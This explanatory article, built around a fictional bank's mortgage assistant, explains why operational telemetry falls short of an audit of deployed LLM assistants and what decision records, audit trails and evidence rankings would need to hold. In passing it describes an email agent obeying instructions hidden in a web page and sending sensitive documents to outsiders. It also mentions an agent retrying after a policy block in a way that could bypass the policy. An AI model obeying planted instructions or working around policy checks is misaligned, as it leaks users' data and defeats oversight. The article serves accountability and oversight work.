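# What an audit of deployed generative AI needs beyond operational telemetry

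## What operational telemetry shows and what an audit asks

A large language model (LLM) generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a fragment of text, from the text so far. Banks, hospitals, retailers and public bodies build LLMs into assistants that answer customers, search internal documents and act in other software. Engineers monitor these assistants much as they monitor any online service, by tracking requests, failures, response times and cost, along with the number of tokens, by which model suppliers usually charge. Engineers can tell from these figures whether the service is running. An auditor, a regulator or a customer with a complaint wants to know what the system had received when it gave a particular answer, which rules applied, who had approved them, and whether the answer was acceptable.

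### The path of a request

Take a bank's mortgage assistant. The bank is fictional, but the parts of its system are ordinary ones.

A customer signs in to the bank's website and types a question. The sign-in establishes who is asking and which files the assistant may open for that person. Software around the model then assembles a prompt, the full text that the model will receive, from the bank's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, anything the system has stored about the customer, and the new message. It also searches an index of product guides and lending rules and adds the passages that match best, a step that engineers call retrieval. The model then produces either an answer or a request for a tool, such as an affordability calculator or a query to the customer database. The software runs any requested tool and returns the result to the model, sometimes several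 times. Automatic checks called guardrails can block, alter or flag an input, an output or an action at any point in this process, and one of them commonly inspects the draft answer just before the customer sees it.

Microsoft wrote in its March 2026 post *Observability for AI Systems* that in AI systems, "input is assembled context". The decision context is everything besides the customer's own message that shaped the answer: instructions, earlier turns, retrieved documents, tool results, stored memory, and the customer's identity and permissions. Two customers can type the same sentence and get different answers because their decision contexts differ, even when nothing has malfunctioned. One customer can ask the same question in March and in April and get different answers because somebody updated the index in between. Part of the path from message to answer may also lie outside the bank.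 The company that supplies the model is the provider, and the bank, which uses it under its own authority, is the deployer.

### Telemetry, observability and audit

Telemetry is the data that a running system emits about itself. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that supplies common formats for this data. Its introductory guide, *Observability primer*, divides telemetry into metrics, logs and traces. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as the share of requests that failed in an hour. A log is a timestamped message about an event. A trace follows one request through every service it touches and consists of spans, each covering one unit of work. In the mortgage assistant, one span might cover the search of the document index and another the call to the model. Operational telemetry is the part of this data that shows whether a service is up, fast and affordable. It consists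 of latency (the time a reply takes), error rate, token count and cost.

Observability is operators' ability to work out a system's state from its telemetry. The word comes from control theory, where it measures how well one can infer a system's internal state from its outputs. Engineers use observability mainly for troubleshooting. OpenTelemetry considers an application sufficiently instrumented when its developers can troubleshoot a problem without adding more instrumentation. O'Reilly's *Monitoring distributed systems*, a chapter from Google's book on keeping services reliable, says dashboards should answer basic questions about a service, normally with some form of the "four golden signals" (latency, traffic, errors and saturation). It mentions the analysis of security breaches as a side benefit of monitoring but does not cover it. Engineers also distinguish uptime from good service.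 OpenTelemetry gives the example of a shop whose site never goes down but does not always put the black shoes in the cart when the customer clicks on them.

NIST, the US standards agency, collects several official definitions in its glossary entry *audit*. They agree that an audit is an independent examination of evidence or records against criteria such as policies, controls or procedures. The auditor can come from inside the organization, since one of the definitions expressly includes internal audits, but the people who examine the evidence and reach a finding must not be those who did the work.

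*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditing, auditability and accountability, terms that are often used interchangeably. Auditing is the work people do to reach a finding about a system. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for them to reach one. Accountability is the aim of being able to determine whether the system kept to the rules and who answers for it if it did not. The bank could commission an expensive audit and get no finding because its assistant had left too little evidence. It could also run an auditable assistant that nobody ever audits. The paper divides auditability into five conditions, including protection of the record against undetected changes, and holds that a defensible finding needs all five.

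### A complaint in September

The fictional assistant gives 200,000 answers a month. On 3 March 2026, it recommends a mortgage that is unsuitable for the customer. The mortgage is interest-only, so the customer would pay just the interest each month and owe the whole sum at the end. The customer complains in September. Somebody at the bank opens the dashboard for 3 March and finds a successful request, a median latency of 1.2 seconds and an error rate of 0.1%.

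These figures are good, but none of them bears on the complaint. "Successful" means that the software returned a reply without a technical fault, and the label would be the same if the assistant had recommended the right loan. The median response time does not show how long this particular reply took. At roughly 6,500 answers a day, an error rate of 0.1% means that six or seven requests failed, and the disputed one was not among them. Token counts would add only the amount of text that went in and out.

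The bank needs to find out more than this. The table lists its questions against three levels of recording. Operational metrics are the dashboard figures. A transcript holds the customer's prompt and the assistant's answer. A decision record, which the application writes when it produces an answer, holds the inputs, the decision context, the configuration, the checks, the output and any human action.

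| What the bank must find out | Operational metrics | Transcript | Decision record |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer asked and what the assistant recommended | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the model had received about the customer's income and plans for repaying the loan | No | Only what the customer typed | Yes |
| Which product guides and lending rules the application retrieved, and in which version | No | No | Yes |
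| Which model version, instructions and settings were active on 3 March | No | No | Yes |
| Whether a suitability check ran, with what result, and whether anyone overrode it | No | No | Yes |
| Who had approved the rules and the configuration | No | No | Through a link to the history of changes |
| Whether the recommendation was acceptable | No | Sometimes, on its face | It supplies the evidence; someone must still judge |

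The last row differs from the others because records alone cannot show whether advice was acceptable. Someone has to judge the advice against a standard. But a reviewer who has only the transcript has to guess at the circumstances to which the standard applies.

The mismatch also occurs outside advice. In an example from Microsoft, an agent that handles email leaves its web searches to a second agent. The second agent returns text from a page in which somebody has hidden instructions. The email agent trusts that text, obeys it and sends sensitive documents to outsiders. Throughout, "traditional health metrics stay green". Every component does its technical job, and the failure is in what enters the decision context and where it comes from.

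### The limits of a transcript

Saving every prompt and answer, as many teams start to do once they see that metrics are not enough, also falls short. An article in a 2026 newsletter of ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and govern information systems, explains why. In its example, an internal assistant correctly answers a question about executive pay, but the person who asked was not authorised to see the data behind the answer. A team that checks answers for accuracy would miss this failure of access control.

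The organisation in the example can show that a user asked a question and when the assistant replied. It cannot show what the system retrieved, whether the user had a right to it, whether a policy check ran, whether a safeguard blocked, filtered or allowed the response, or whether anyone or anything bypassed a control. ISACA calls such a record a transcript. It reserves the term "audit trail" for a record that covers four things: who or what initiated the request; which data the system retrieved, referenced, filtered or denied, and whether that use was authorised; which policies and controls were in force; and which model, configuration and data snapshot were active at the time. An audit trail has to trace the request's path through the controls, but nobody has to interpret the model's internals to produce it.

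The article is an opinion piece and presents no data, but its argument hardly needs any, because very different events can produce the same transcript. In the pay example, the access check might have run and wrongly passed, or a developer might have switched it off the week before. The transcript would be identical either way, so reading it can't show which happened. In the mortgage case, the customer's income may never have reached the prompt, retrieval may have returned a lending guide that the bank had withdrawn, or a suitability check may have flagged the draft but been set not to block it. Each problem would need a different repair by a different team, and would change how many other customers the bank should worry about.

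ISACA's fourth matter, the state of the system at the time, becomes more important as the months pass. By September the bank may have changed the model, the instructions and half the index. Asking the assistant the customer's question again would then test the September system rather than the one the customer used.

### Whether observability tools already suffice

Platforms made for LLM applications, such as LangSmith, Langfuse and Datadog's LLM product, record much more than latency and transcripts. According to *AI Trust OS* (2026), which proposes to reuse this data for governance, a trace on such a platform covers which model ran, which part of the application called it, which retrieval steps came before the call, whether the software stripped personal data from the logged text, whether the output was evaluated, and how much time and how many tokens the call used. Some configurations also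 keep the full input and output.

Microsoft also asks for the identity behind the request, the origin of retrieved content, the arguments passed to each tool and the permissions in effect. It adds evaluation and governance to the traditional logs, metrics and traces, and suggests that a system may not be ready for production if its owners cannot reconstruct an agent's run. In a 2025 guest post for VentureBeat, software engineering leader SaiKrishna Koorapati proposes three layers of telemetry (prompts and context, policies and controls, outcomes and feedback), joined by a common trace identifier so that anyone can replay or audit any decision. *Traccia* (2026) describes a governance platform built on OpenTelemetry and treats observability as the foundation of AI governance. Common formats are being developed too, though OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*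 are still marked "Development".

If the bank had followed Microsoft's full list on 3 March and kept the results, most rows of the table would have an answer. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "observability" means. Microsoft uses the word to include identity, permissions and governance, while its critics mean debugging tools as companies usually run them. Usual practice seems to be limited. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) states that few organisations can reliably assess output quality in production beyond error rates and latency. The stronger promises also lack support. Koorapati offers a layer that answers 90% of governance and product questions after six weeks' work, but doesn't explain how that figure was calculated. The opening story, about an unnamed bank whose auditors found 18% of critical loan cases misrouted, is at best an illustration. Microsoft sells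 several of the products it recommends.

Even if the tools can hold the right fields, operational telemetry still falls short of what an audit needs in purpose, completeness and trustworthiness, as well as in the choice of metrics.

Teams choose which fields to record based on what they need the records for. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, survey research on LLM agents that trade and conclude that agent observability "was built for engineers who operate agents" and not for independent review. Their test is whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone, including its inputs, retrieved context, tool calls, output and any human intervention. No study they reviewed records everything needed to do this. Those studies cover research systems for trading, so the finding applies to a bank's mortgage assistant only by analogy.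 *Who judges the judges?* (2026) makes a similar complaint about Langfuse, Prometheus and Grafana, three widely used tools that it says provide solid technical observability but "no regulatory compliance signal".

In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) concede that engineers can extend observability platforms with custom spans, tags and scores, and that this is easier than they had earlier thought. But they argue that each team does so in its own way. They compare the result to storing customer addresses in free-text notes instead of separate database columns for city, state and postcode. They propose their own record format because they want to compare agents' reasoning across many runs, but an auditor who wants to ask the same question about 200,000 answers has the same problem.

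If a log omits a field, it may be impossible to recover that information later. Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove a small result of this kind about delegated authority in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*. Suppose that a customer and a bank adviser both set the mortgage assistant to work on one application on the same afternoon, and the log shows three reads of the income file, each by the assistant and each permitted. If the log doesn't record on whose authority each read took place, every way of dividing the reads between the two people fits it equally well, so later analysis cannot identify the true one. (The paper's own worked example is flawed because its two supposedly rival divisions are identical, but the general result does not depend on it.) Adding a session number helps only partly, because retries can spread one person's authority over several sessions,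 and an agent that hands work to another agent starts new ones.

Operational telemetry can be incomplete because an operator doesn't need most of the data. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* guide advises that a team whose requests mostly succeed, with acceptable latency and no errors, does not need every trace, and that in high-volume systems a sample of 1% or less can represent the rest very accurately. This is statistically sound but nearly useless for one complainant, because under random sampling at 1%, the trace of 3 March has a one in a hundred chance of existing. Sampling after requests finish can ensure that traces with errors are kept, but the disputed request had no errors. OpenTelemetry also warns against sampling where regulation forbids dropping data, or where traffic is light, at tens of traces a second or fewer. The bank's assistant produces fewer than one trace every ten seconds,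 so if the bank samples them, somebody has probably carried over a setting from busier systems.

Traces may also be deleted before an audit needs them. LangChain's *Can I recover deleted traces in LangSmith?* explains that LangSmith permanently deletes new traces after 14 days unless the customer changes the setting. On that default, the trace of 3 March is gone by 17 March. The extended tier keeps traces for 400 days, which would have covered the September complaint, but nobody at the bank would have had reason to change the setting while the traces served only for debugging. According to LangChain's *usage and billing* page, the monitoring graphs stay accurate after the traces behind them expire, so the bank would still have its dashboard but not the trace. Datadog's *Data Retention Periods* gives 15 or 30 days for the indexed spans of its application-monitoring product, depending on the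 plan, but Datadog keeps any trace that someone has viewed for as long as the account exists. Whether the trace is still available in September could therefore depend on whether an engineer happened to open it in March.

Even a trace that survives may be incomplete. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that queries customer records and sends an email. The log shows both steps but omits that a policy check blocked the first version of the email, that the agent retried with altered text, and that a human approved the second attempt. Without those events, an auditor cannot tell ordinary operation from a retry that bypassed the policy. They say approvals, retries and fallbacks are among the things that current traces represent worst.

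Critics object most forcefully that telemetry is untrustworthy, but the evidence for this is narrower than it sounds. Nian and colleagues write that observability tools leave the protection of evidence "entirely unaddressed", and that only two of the approaches they compared offer any tamper-evident record. However, their comparison has only one entry for observability, a 2024 paper that surveyed 17 tools, and they acknowledge that all their evidence comes from open-source projects. A commercial platform may protect its logs better than this suggests. The bank would have to find out, because the people who built the assistant may well administer the store that holds its traces. In LangSmith, a user can manually delete a trace, and LangChain's support staff cannot restore it. Even if the bank replaced median latency on its dashboard with a score for answer quality, a far better metric, an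 auditor would still have to ask who could have changed the underlying data.

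## Deciding what the audit must establish

If a complaint arrives in September about an answer the bank's assistant gave in March, nobody can add missing fields to the March record. The bank therefore has to decide in advance what an audit finding about an answer would contain, and record the fields needed to support it.

Nian and colleagues write such a finding in a fixed form, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). The five parts are an action (s), its context (c), a verdict of "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy (ν), the party or chain of parties responsible (r), and the protection on the supporting record (σ). A finding on the mortgage complaint might read as follows. On 3 March the assistant recommended an interest-only mortgage (the action), on its second attempt, after a guardrail had blocked the first draft (the context). The recommendation violated version 4 of the bank's rule that an income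 check must come first (the verdict). The lending team had removed the check from the assistant's instructions a week earlier, with its manager's approval (the responsibility). The supporting records carry digital signatures, so an outsider can test whether anyone has changed them (the integrity).

The bank can work out what it needs to record from that paragraph. To reach the verdict, an auditor needs the wording of version 4, the time of the recommendation, and the time and customer number of any income check. An entry that reads "income check done" without a time would not help, because the rule concerns the order of events. To assign responsibility, the auditor needs the history of changes to the assistant, with names. The bank therefore works backwards from the finding. It drafts the finding, splits the rule into conditions, lists the fields each condition depends on, and decides which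 software or person will write each field. A team that starts from whatever its tracing tool collects by default may discover in September that it has plenty of data but no record of when the income check took place.

### Five conditions and their measures

Nian and colleagues attach a condition to each part of the finding and propose ways to measure how well a system meets it.

Action recoverability concerns what happened. The deployer decides which actions are relevant, such as tool calls, database queries, external requests, file operations and approvals. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that left at least one field in the record. Record fidelity is the share of needed fields that the record holds for each covered action, averaged over the covered actions.

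Suppose the assistant took four relevant actions on 3 March. It read the customer's income file, searched the index of lending guides, ran the affordability calculator and submitted its draft to a suitability check. For each action the bank needs five fields: the name of the action, the time, the identity behind it, the arguments passed and the result returned. The log omits the suitability check and records only the name, time and identity for the other three actions. Action coverage is therefore 3/4, or 0.75, and record fidelity is 3/5, or 0.6. An auditor would know that the assistant had run a calculation, but not which figures went in or what came out, and would have no sign that the suitability check took place. Fidelity ignores the unlogged action, so either figure alone overstates how complete the record is. The bank has nine of the 20 fields it needs, or 45%.

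Lifecycle coverage concerns the context. It is the share of a run's phases whose existence and kind an auditor can infer from the record, where a phase is an unbroken stretch of the same kind of step. If the assistant retrieved documents, wrote a draft, failed a check, wrote another draft, passed the check and replied, the run had six phases. A log of only the successful path shows four of them, so coverage is 0.67. A companion measure, gap burden, adds up the length of the missing phases in steps or in time, because coverage counts a missing phase the same whether it is one step long or a thousand.

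The verdict depends on policy checkability, which is measured mainly by the share of the deployer's policies that are decidable. A policy is decidable if the record is enough to reach a verdict of "comply" or "violate".

The measure for responsibility is attribution completeness, the share of relevant actions for which the record preserves the whole chain from the component that carried out the action back to the person or organisation that initiated it. An action with only part of its chain recorded counts as unattributed, as when the log shows that the calculator ran at the assistant's request but not which customer or adviser started the session.

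Evidence integrity has four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without detection. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but the entries are not cryptographically linked. At level 2, a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data, links each entry to its neighbour, so changing one entry breaks the links that follow. At level 3, the entries carry digital signatures, so a third party can verify them without relying on the system that produced them.

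Action coverage, lifecycle coverage and attribution completeness each measure a share of what actually happened, and an auditor cannot get that total from the log under examination. The mortgage example provides the total of four actions, but a real auditor would have to find it elsewhere, for instance in the customer database's access log or the calculator's own log. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure for phases has a similar problem, because it does not by itself distinguish a retry that never happened from one that nobody logged. They suggest that systems may need explicit markers at the start and end of each phase.

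### Four rules for the mortgage assistant

The framework covers structural policies, which are rules an auditor can check mechanically against recorded fields. The table lists four such rules for the mortgage assistant and shows which kind of recording lets an auditor check each one.

| Rule | Fields the auditor needs | Operational metrics | Transcript | Decision record with audit trail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
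| An income check precedes any recommendation | Time and customer number of the check; time of the recommendation | No | No | Yes |
| The bank had cleared every retrieved document for customers | Identifier and version of each document; its clearance status at that moment | No | No | Yes |
| The required risk warning appears in the answer | Text that reached the customer; wording that the rule prescribed | No | Yes | Yes |
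| Someone with authority had approved the configuration in force | Identifier of the configuration; approver and date of approval | No | No | Yes |
| Policies decidable | | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

An auditor can tell from the transcript whether the warning rule was followed only if the bank prescribes fixed wording and the transcript holds the text the customer saw, not a draft that a guardrail later altered. Without fixed wording, whether a warning was "clear" is a matter of opinion. The decision record alone would settle three of the rules. For the approval, the auditor also needs the audit trail, because the application can record which configuration it was running but cannot verify who approved it.

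A score of 4 of 4 means that an auditor can reach a verdict on all four rules, and all four verdicts could be breaches. The score also counts every rule equally, regardless of importance. By convention, a deployer with no structural policies scores 1, since none of its policies is undecidable. The score is therefore of little use without the list of rules.

### The cost of one missing field

Nian and colleagues prove that if a structural policy requires a field that is missing from every recorded step that could bear on the policy, then the policy is undecidable, however many events the log contains. The proof pools all the fields that the log holds about those steps. By definition, an auditor can decide the policy only if this pool includes every field the policy requires. A field missing from every step is also missing from the pool, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

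They call this "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from the definition, but its practical consequence is large. If the bank's developers left the customer number out of the entries for income checks, nobody can match a check to a recommendation. The gap affects every recommendation among the 200,000 answers the assistant gives each month, and keeping the same log for longer or saving every prompt in full would not fix it.

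The proposition is slightly too strong for compound rules. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, check policies against incomplete logs by marking each elementary condition as true, false or unknown. "A and B" is false whenever A is false, even if B is unknown, and "A or B" is true whenever A is true. Suppose the bank had merged two of its rules into one, so that a recommendation must both follow an income check and carry the risk warning. If the warning is absent, the assistant broke the merged rule, even if the log holds nothing about income checks. Under the definition in the proof, however, the rule would be undecidable because a required field is missing. The bank can avoid this discrepancy by writing one condition per rule.

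Under the three-valued logic, when a rule joins several requirements with "and", gaps in a log also make compliance harder to establish than a breach, because one failed requirement establishes a breach, while compliance requires all of them to be met. The procedure returns whatever it cannot settle as a smaller "residual policy", which someone can check once more information arrives. However, Garg and colleagues point out that an auditor can infer a violation from the absence of an entry, such as a record of consent, only if the log is complete for the period in question.

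### From one answer to a claim about all of them

A bank usually wants to make a broader claim than "this answer complied", such as "an income check precedes every recommendation". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) extends the five-condition framework, which Zhao also worked on, from single actions to such claims. A claim is auditable when its maker has specified four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the obtainable records that would settle the claim and who writes each of them, and the decision rule. The scheme adapts a test from professional assurance, where practitioners check whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before accepting an engagement.

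In Zhao's worked example, which uses invented records, a firm says that "a person approves every external email" sent by its document agent. The auditable version of that claim covers only emails with attachments sent to outside addresses in March 2026 under version 3 of a named policy. The policy requires a signed-in person to have approved, in advance, a permission that names the recipient and the attachment. The agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server records permissions, and a mail gateway records outgoing emails.

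For one email, all three records agree and the email complies. For another, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation under the user's account, but the server has no permission covering the email. If the server's log is complete, this email alone disproves the claim for the whole month. A third email also lacks a permission in the surviving records, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. Zhao's verdict for this email is "undecidable", and calling it a violation would be wrong because the permission may have existed. The lost log is itself a finding about record-keeping.

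An audit can find a claim about many actions contradicted, supported or undecidable. One authenticated exception is enough to contradict it. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that every action in scope complied and that none is missing from the count. Checking that none is missing requires a source that the agent does not write.

The bank could rewrite its own sentence along these lines. Suppose an outside company verifies incomes for it. The claim might then be that whenever the assistant delivered a recommendation of a named mortgage product between 1 and 31 March, an income check on the same customer had already been completed, under version 4 of the rule. The assistant's software writes the decision records, the outside company logs its checks, and the bank's web server separately logs each message delivered to a customer. An auditor could compare these three sets of records to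 look for recommendations without a check and delivered messages without a decision record.

Rewriting the claim also reveals that somebody must decide what counts as a recommendation. If the assistant tells a customer that many people in the same position choose an interest-only loan, a search for "I recommend" will miss it.

### Criteria that need judgement

The customer complains that the mortgage was unsuitable. The complaint could be justified even if the assistant followed all four structural rules on 3 March, and this is the most serious limit on everything above. Nian and colleagues say that their framework handles only machine-checkable rules and list the rest as an open problem.

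*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) illustrates the boundary with a duty to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Software can check whether a disclosure was on time by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict was material takes judgement. Software that passed every disclosure mentioning a conflict would certify compliance that nobody had assessed. Lawyers draw a similar line between rules, whose content is fixed before anyone acts, and standards, whose content is settled only when someone judges the conduct. Suitability is a standard, and fairness usually is too. Fairness is also harder to assess because the record of one customer's answer does not show how the assistant treated anyone else.

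System design can shift this boundary to some extent. Garg and colleagues applied their method to HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. In a formal version of its 84 clauses on sending health information, they counted 881 elementary conditions and classed 578 as subjective, such as whether a hospital believes that a death was suspicious. They estimated that a little design effort, such as standardizing message formats, would make 402 of the 578 mechanical. The mechanical share would rise from 34% to 80%, and software could settle 17 clauses completely. These figures count conditions in the legal text, not hospital cases, and the researchers had no data on how often each clause applies.

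Much of this gain comes from making the judgement earlier. If every message carries a label for its purpose, a program can check the label, but the sender still has to choose it, and the method works whether or not they choose well. Similarly, under the bank's rule about cleared documents, an auditor can check mechanically whether each document had a clearance on 3 March, but the rule doesn't cover whether the person who cleared it had read it properly.

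LLMs may not reliably sort a bank's obligations into mechanical and judgement-based ones. Rhodes tested four models on 832 conditions from six collections, producing about 22,000 labels. On obvious cases the models agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.92 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, agreement fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. On the operating rules of an AI agent, the models all erred in the same direction, each calling between 29% and 71% of the judgement-based conditions mechanical. According to Rhodes, such rules read as mechanical because they name fields, such as one recording that a customer's consent was logged.

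The error rates are less certain than the disagreement, because an LLM assigned the reference labels for the real rules and the agent's rules included only 24 judgement-based conditions. The four models are also old, although a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later did worse on the agent's rules, at 92%. Rhodes is mainly concerned with systems that encounter new obligations while they run, but a bank that writes its own rules for one assistant can have its compliance staff sort them once, before launch, so it has little reason to delegate the task to a model.

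For a judgement-based criterion, the bank still works backwards, but from what the person judging will need, which is the written standard and the facts it refers to. For an interest-only mortgage, those facts would include the customer's income, the plan for repaying the capital and the alternatives on offer. The record should also preserve the judge's name and reasons. The bank can check the mechanical parts separately, such as whether a repayment plan is on file, and leave a person to decide whether the plan is credible. Rhodes warns against taking this too far, citing psychiatry, where more specific diagnostic criteria led to more agreement among clinicians but not to more valid diagnoses. A suitability checklist could likewise give the bank consistent answers that don't establish whether the mortgage is suitable.

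### Thresholds and the number five

Nian and colleagues formally define a run as auditable when seven measures meet their thresholds: action coverage, record fidelity, lifecycle coverage, gap burden, the share of decidable policies, attribution completeness and the integrity level. The deployer chooses the thresholds, but the paper gives no method for doing so and lists this as a limitation. Every system passes at the most lenient settings, so a buyer learns little from a supplier's claim that its product is auditable in this sense without seeing the thresholds and the lists of relevant actions and rules.

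Thresholds on averages can also mislead. Coverage of 0.95 may be acceptable if the missing 5% are searches of the lending guides, but if they are income checks, the bank can't defend its recommendations to the customers concerned. It would do better to require full coverage of the actions that a rule depends on and tolerate gaps elsewhere.

The paper also argues that there should be exactly five conditions, because the finding has five parts and each needs its own condition. Each condition can fail while the others hold. Proposed sixth conditions either reduce to one of the five or constrain how an audit is designed. For example, speed of detection falls under policy checkability, and privacy limits what one may collect but is not part of auditability.

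The argument depends on accepting the form of the finding, since a different form would yield a different list. Nian and colleagues concede that they have no formal proof of completeness, and two omissions seem important in practice. Their definition of auditability includes preserving and exposing evidence, but none of their measures concerns how long the evidence lasts or whether an auditor can get it. Coverage reflects retention indirectly, because if the bank deletes its traces after 14 days, coverage measured in September will be zero. The measures don't reflect access even indirectly, because a supplier could hold a flawless record and refuse to hand it over.

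The other omission is completeness. The integrity levels describe protection against changes to existing entries, but a signed log can still omit events. Zhao later made completeness a separate requirement from integrity. Action coverage accounts for missing events in principle, but the auditor can calculate it only with an independent count of actions, which the original five conditions do not require.

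Some findings probably do not need all five conditions. The bank can establish that the risk warning was missing, and compensate the customer, without the full chain of responsibility, but it needs the chain to prevent a recurrence. The five conditions work better as a checklist for deciding what a given finding requires than as a definition that a system either meets or fails. The group has tested parts of the scheme separately with its own tools, including the delay that recording adds and recovery when logs are missing, but has not yet carried out a complete audit with all five conditions.

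### Ranking the evidence

Two records can contain the same field but deserve different degrees of trust. Ren and colleagues rank evidence about trading agents the way auditors rank evidence about companies. The rank depends on the evidence's source, support and integrity. Source is whether someone declared, observed or inferred the fact. Support can be a plain observation, a check against a constraint or a test by intervention. Integrity ranges from self-reported through independently observed to tamper-evident.

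In their running example, a fictional trade, an altered headline about Nvidia reaches an agent's news feed. The agent stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive and places two orders, for 2,000 and then 1,000 shares. The table lists the five levels, weakest first, with what each would mean for that trade and for the mortgage complaint.

| Level | The trade | The mortgage complaint |
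|---|---|---|
| The system's own account | The agent's stated reason and its 90% confidence | The assistant's explanation of why it chose an interest-only loan |
| Internal records | The stored belief, the model version, the approval of the order | The decision record and the audit trail |
| Re-performance and stress testing | Running the decision again with and without the headline | Replay of the customer's question under the March configuration |
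| Model inspection | Examining the model's internal activity or its probabilities | The same, if the provider allows it |
| External confirmation | The broker's statement | The outside company's log of income checks; the customer's saved copy of the answer |

In the example, the agent's books show 3,000 shares. The broker's statement shows 2,800 because the broker filled only 800 of the second order. An auditor who relied on the agent's books would have accepted a false figure, no matter how well the bank or firm had protected those books.

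When writing up a finding, the auditor cites the identifier of each record behind it and that record's level in the ranking, as Ren and colleagues require of their proposed audit assistant. A finding that depends on several fields is only as strong as the weakest field it needs. Ren and colleagues also require that nobody sign off a stage of the process on the agent's own account alone, since stated reasoning can diverge from what produced the decision, and that every stage have at least one source of evidence outside the agent's control. A trace that someone can edit without leaving a mark ranks no higher than an internal record, and one that the agent can rewrite ranks as self-report, however detailed it is.

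Ren and colleagues reviewed studies of trading agents. The most common kind of evidence in these studies was re-performance, mostly reruns on altered or later data, and the rarest was external confirmation. The studies seldom recorded what an auditor needs to reconstruct a decision. Reasoning text and time-stamped inputs were the most common signals, while human interventions, external records and reruns on identical inputs each appeared in only a few studies. A single coder assigned these categories, often from summaries, so the pattern is provisional.

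The ranking measures independence, but an independent record can still be irrelevant to what the audit must establish. The broker's statement proves how many shares changed hands but not whether anyone had authorised the order. The ranking of the middle levels is also debatable. A rerun ranks above an internal record, but a model may give a different answer to identical input. The auditor would then learn something about the model's variability but little about what happened on 3 March.

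Applying the ranking to the bank's four rules shows where more recording would help. The outside company's log can confirm the income check and the customer's copy can confirm the warning, so the bank's own entries for those two mainly need to match these outside records. The bank has only internal records of the retrieved documents, unless it keeps a copy of the March index and repeats the search. No outsider witnesses the approval of a configuration, so the best the bank can do is have the approval recorded, at the moment the manager gives it, by a separate system that the assistant's developers cannot edit.

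## Recording the inputs and context of each answer

In the few seconds the mortgage assistant took to answer on 3 March, its software held nearly everything that an auditor will want in September: the customer's identity, the passages it had retrieved, the figures it was sending to the calculator and the draft that a guardrail rejected. Software like this normally discards most of that material once it has delivered an answer, so the application has to write the decision record while it is answering.

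### The fields and the record of 3 March

The table lists each field in the record, what an auditor can learn from it, and an invented entry for the disputed answer.

| Field | What an auditor can find out | Entry for 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Requester and permissions | Who asked, on whose behalf, and which files the assistant could open for that person | Customer 20817, signed in, on own behalf; own accounts only |
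| User message | What the customer wanted | "I need the lowest monthly payment on £240,000. Which mortgage should I take?" |
| Earlier turns | What the customer had already said in this conversation | Two turns, about fees and the length of the loan |
| Final assembled prompt | What the model received, in what order, and what the software cut | Full text of both prompts, one per draft |
| Retrieval query | What the software searched for | "interest-only mortgage rate 25 years" |
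| Document identifiers and versions | Which texts the answer could draw on, and whether they were current | Rate sheet, version of 24 February, passage 14; interest-only guide, version 6, passage 3 |
| Access decisions | Whether the customer had a right to each text, and what the software withheld | Both passages allowed; a passage from the staff underwriting manual denied |
| Tool arguments and results | Which figures went into a calculation and what came out | Income file: £58,000, as the customer stated it. Calculator: £240,000, interest-only at 4.1%; result £820 a month. Outside income check: not run |
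| Memory read or written | What the assistant carried over from earlier conversations | Read: "Customer will repay the loan by selling a second property", stored 12 January. Written: nothing |
| Retries and fallbacks | Whether this was the first attempt, and what stopped the others | The suitability check blocked draft 1 (no repayment plan) and passed draft 2. No fallback model |
| Output as delivered | What the customer read | Full text, sent at 14:12:19 |
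| Human edits or approval | Who changed or approved the answer | None |

Each entry also has a timestamp, and all entries for the same answer share an identifier. Another field holds the identifier of the configuration in use, so an auditor can look up the model, prompt and guardrail versions.

An auditor can learn a lot from these few lines. The customer asked for the lowest monthly payment, but the software searched only for interest-only mortgages, so the model may never have received the alternatives. The calculator used an income that nobody had verified and covered only one type of loan. At the same rate over 25 years, a mortgage that also repaid the capital would have cost about £1,280 a month, but nothing in the record shows that the assistant calculated this. The suitability check blocked the first draft because it lacked a repayment plan. The second draft included one, although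 the customer had not mentioned any that day.

Developers can easily leave access decisions out of the log, since a search function usually returns only the passages the user is allowed to see. But if the withheld passage from the underwriting manual contained a limit on interest-only lending, its absence would help explain the answer. Developers also tend to log the output when the model returns it. A guardrail may still alter that text, so the application should log the output again when delivering it to the user.

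The entries "not run" and "none" matter as much as the others. If the field for human edits were blank, an auditor could not tell whether nobody had edited the answer or the edits had not been logged. Mishra and Sharad apply this principle in their design for logging agents' actions. When the software cannot determine who authorized an action, it must record the authority as unknown rather than omit the field.

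*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, gives a longer list of what a trace can hold, including intermediate claims and messages between agents. A bank with a single assistant can leave out the messages. Whether to record the model's stated reasons is harder to decide. Ren and colleagues include them in their example record of a fictional Nvidia trade, but mark them as the only field that relies on the agent's own account. The bank could do the same, provided nobody later mistakes the explanation for a log of what happened.

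### Content, references and hashes

For most of these fields, the application can store the content itself, a reference to its location, or a hash of it. References are attractive because they are short and the bank already stores its lending guides, but they work only while the content stays in the same place.

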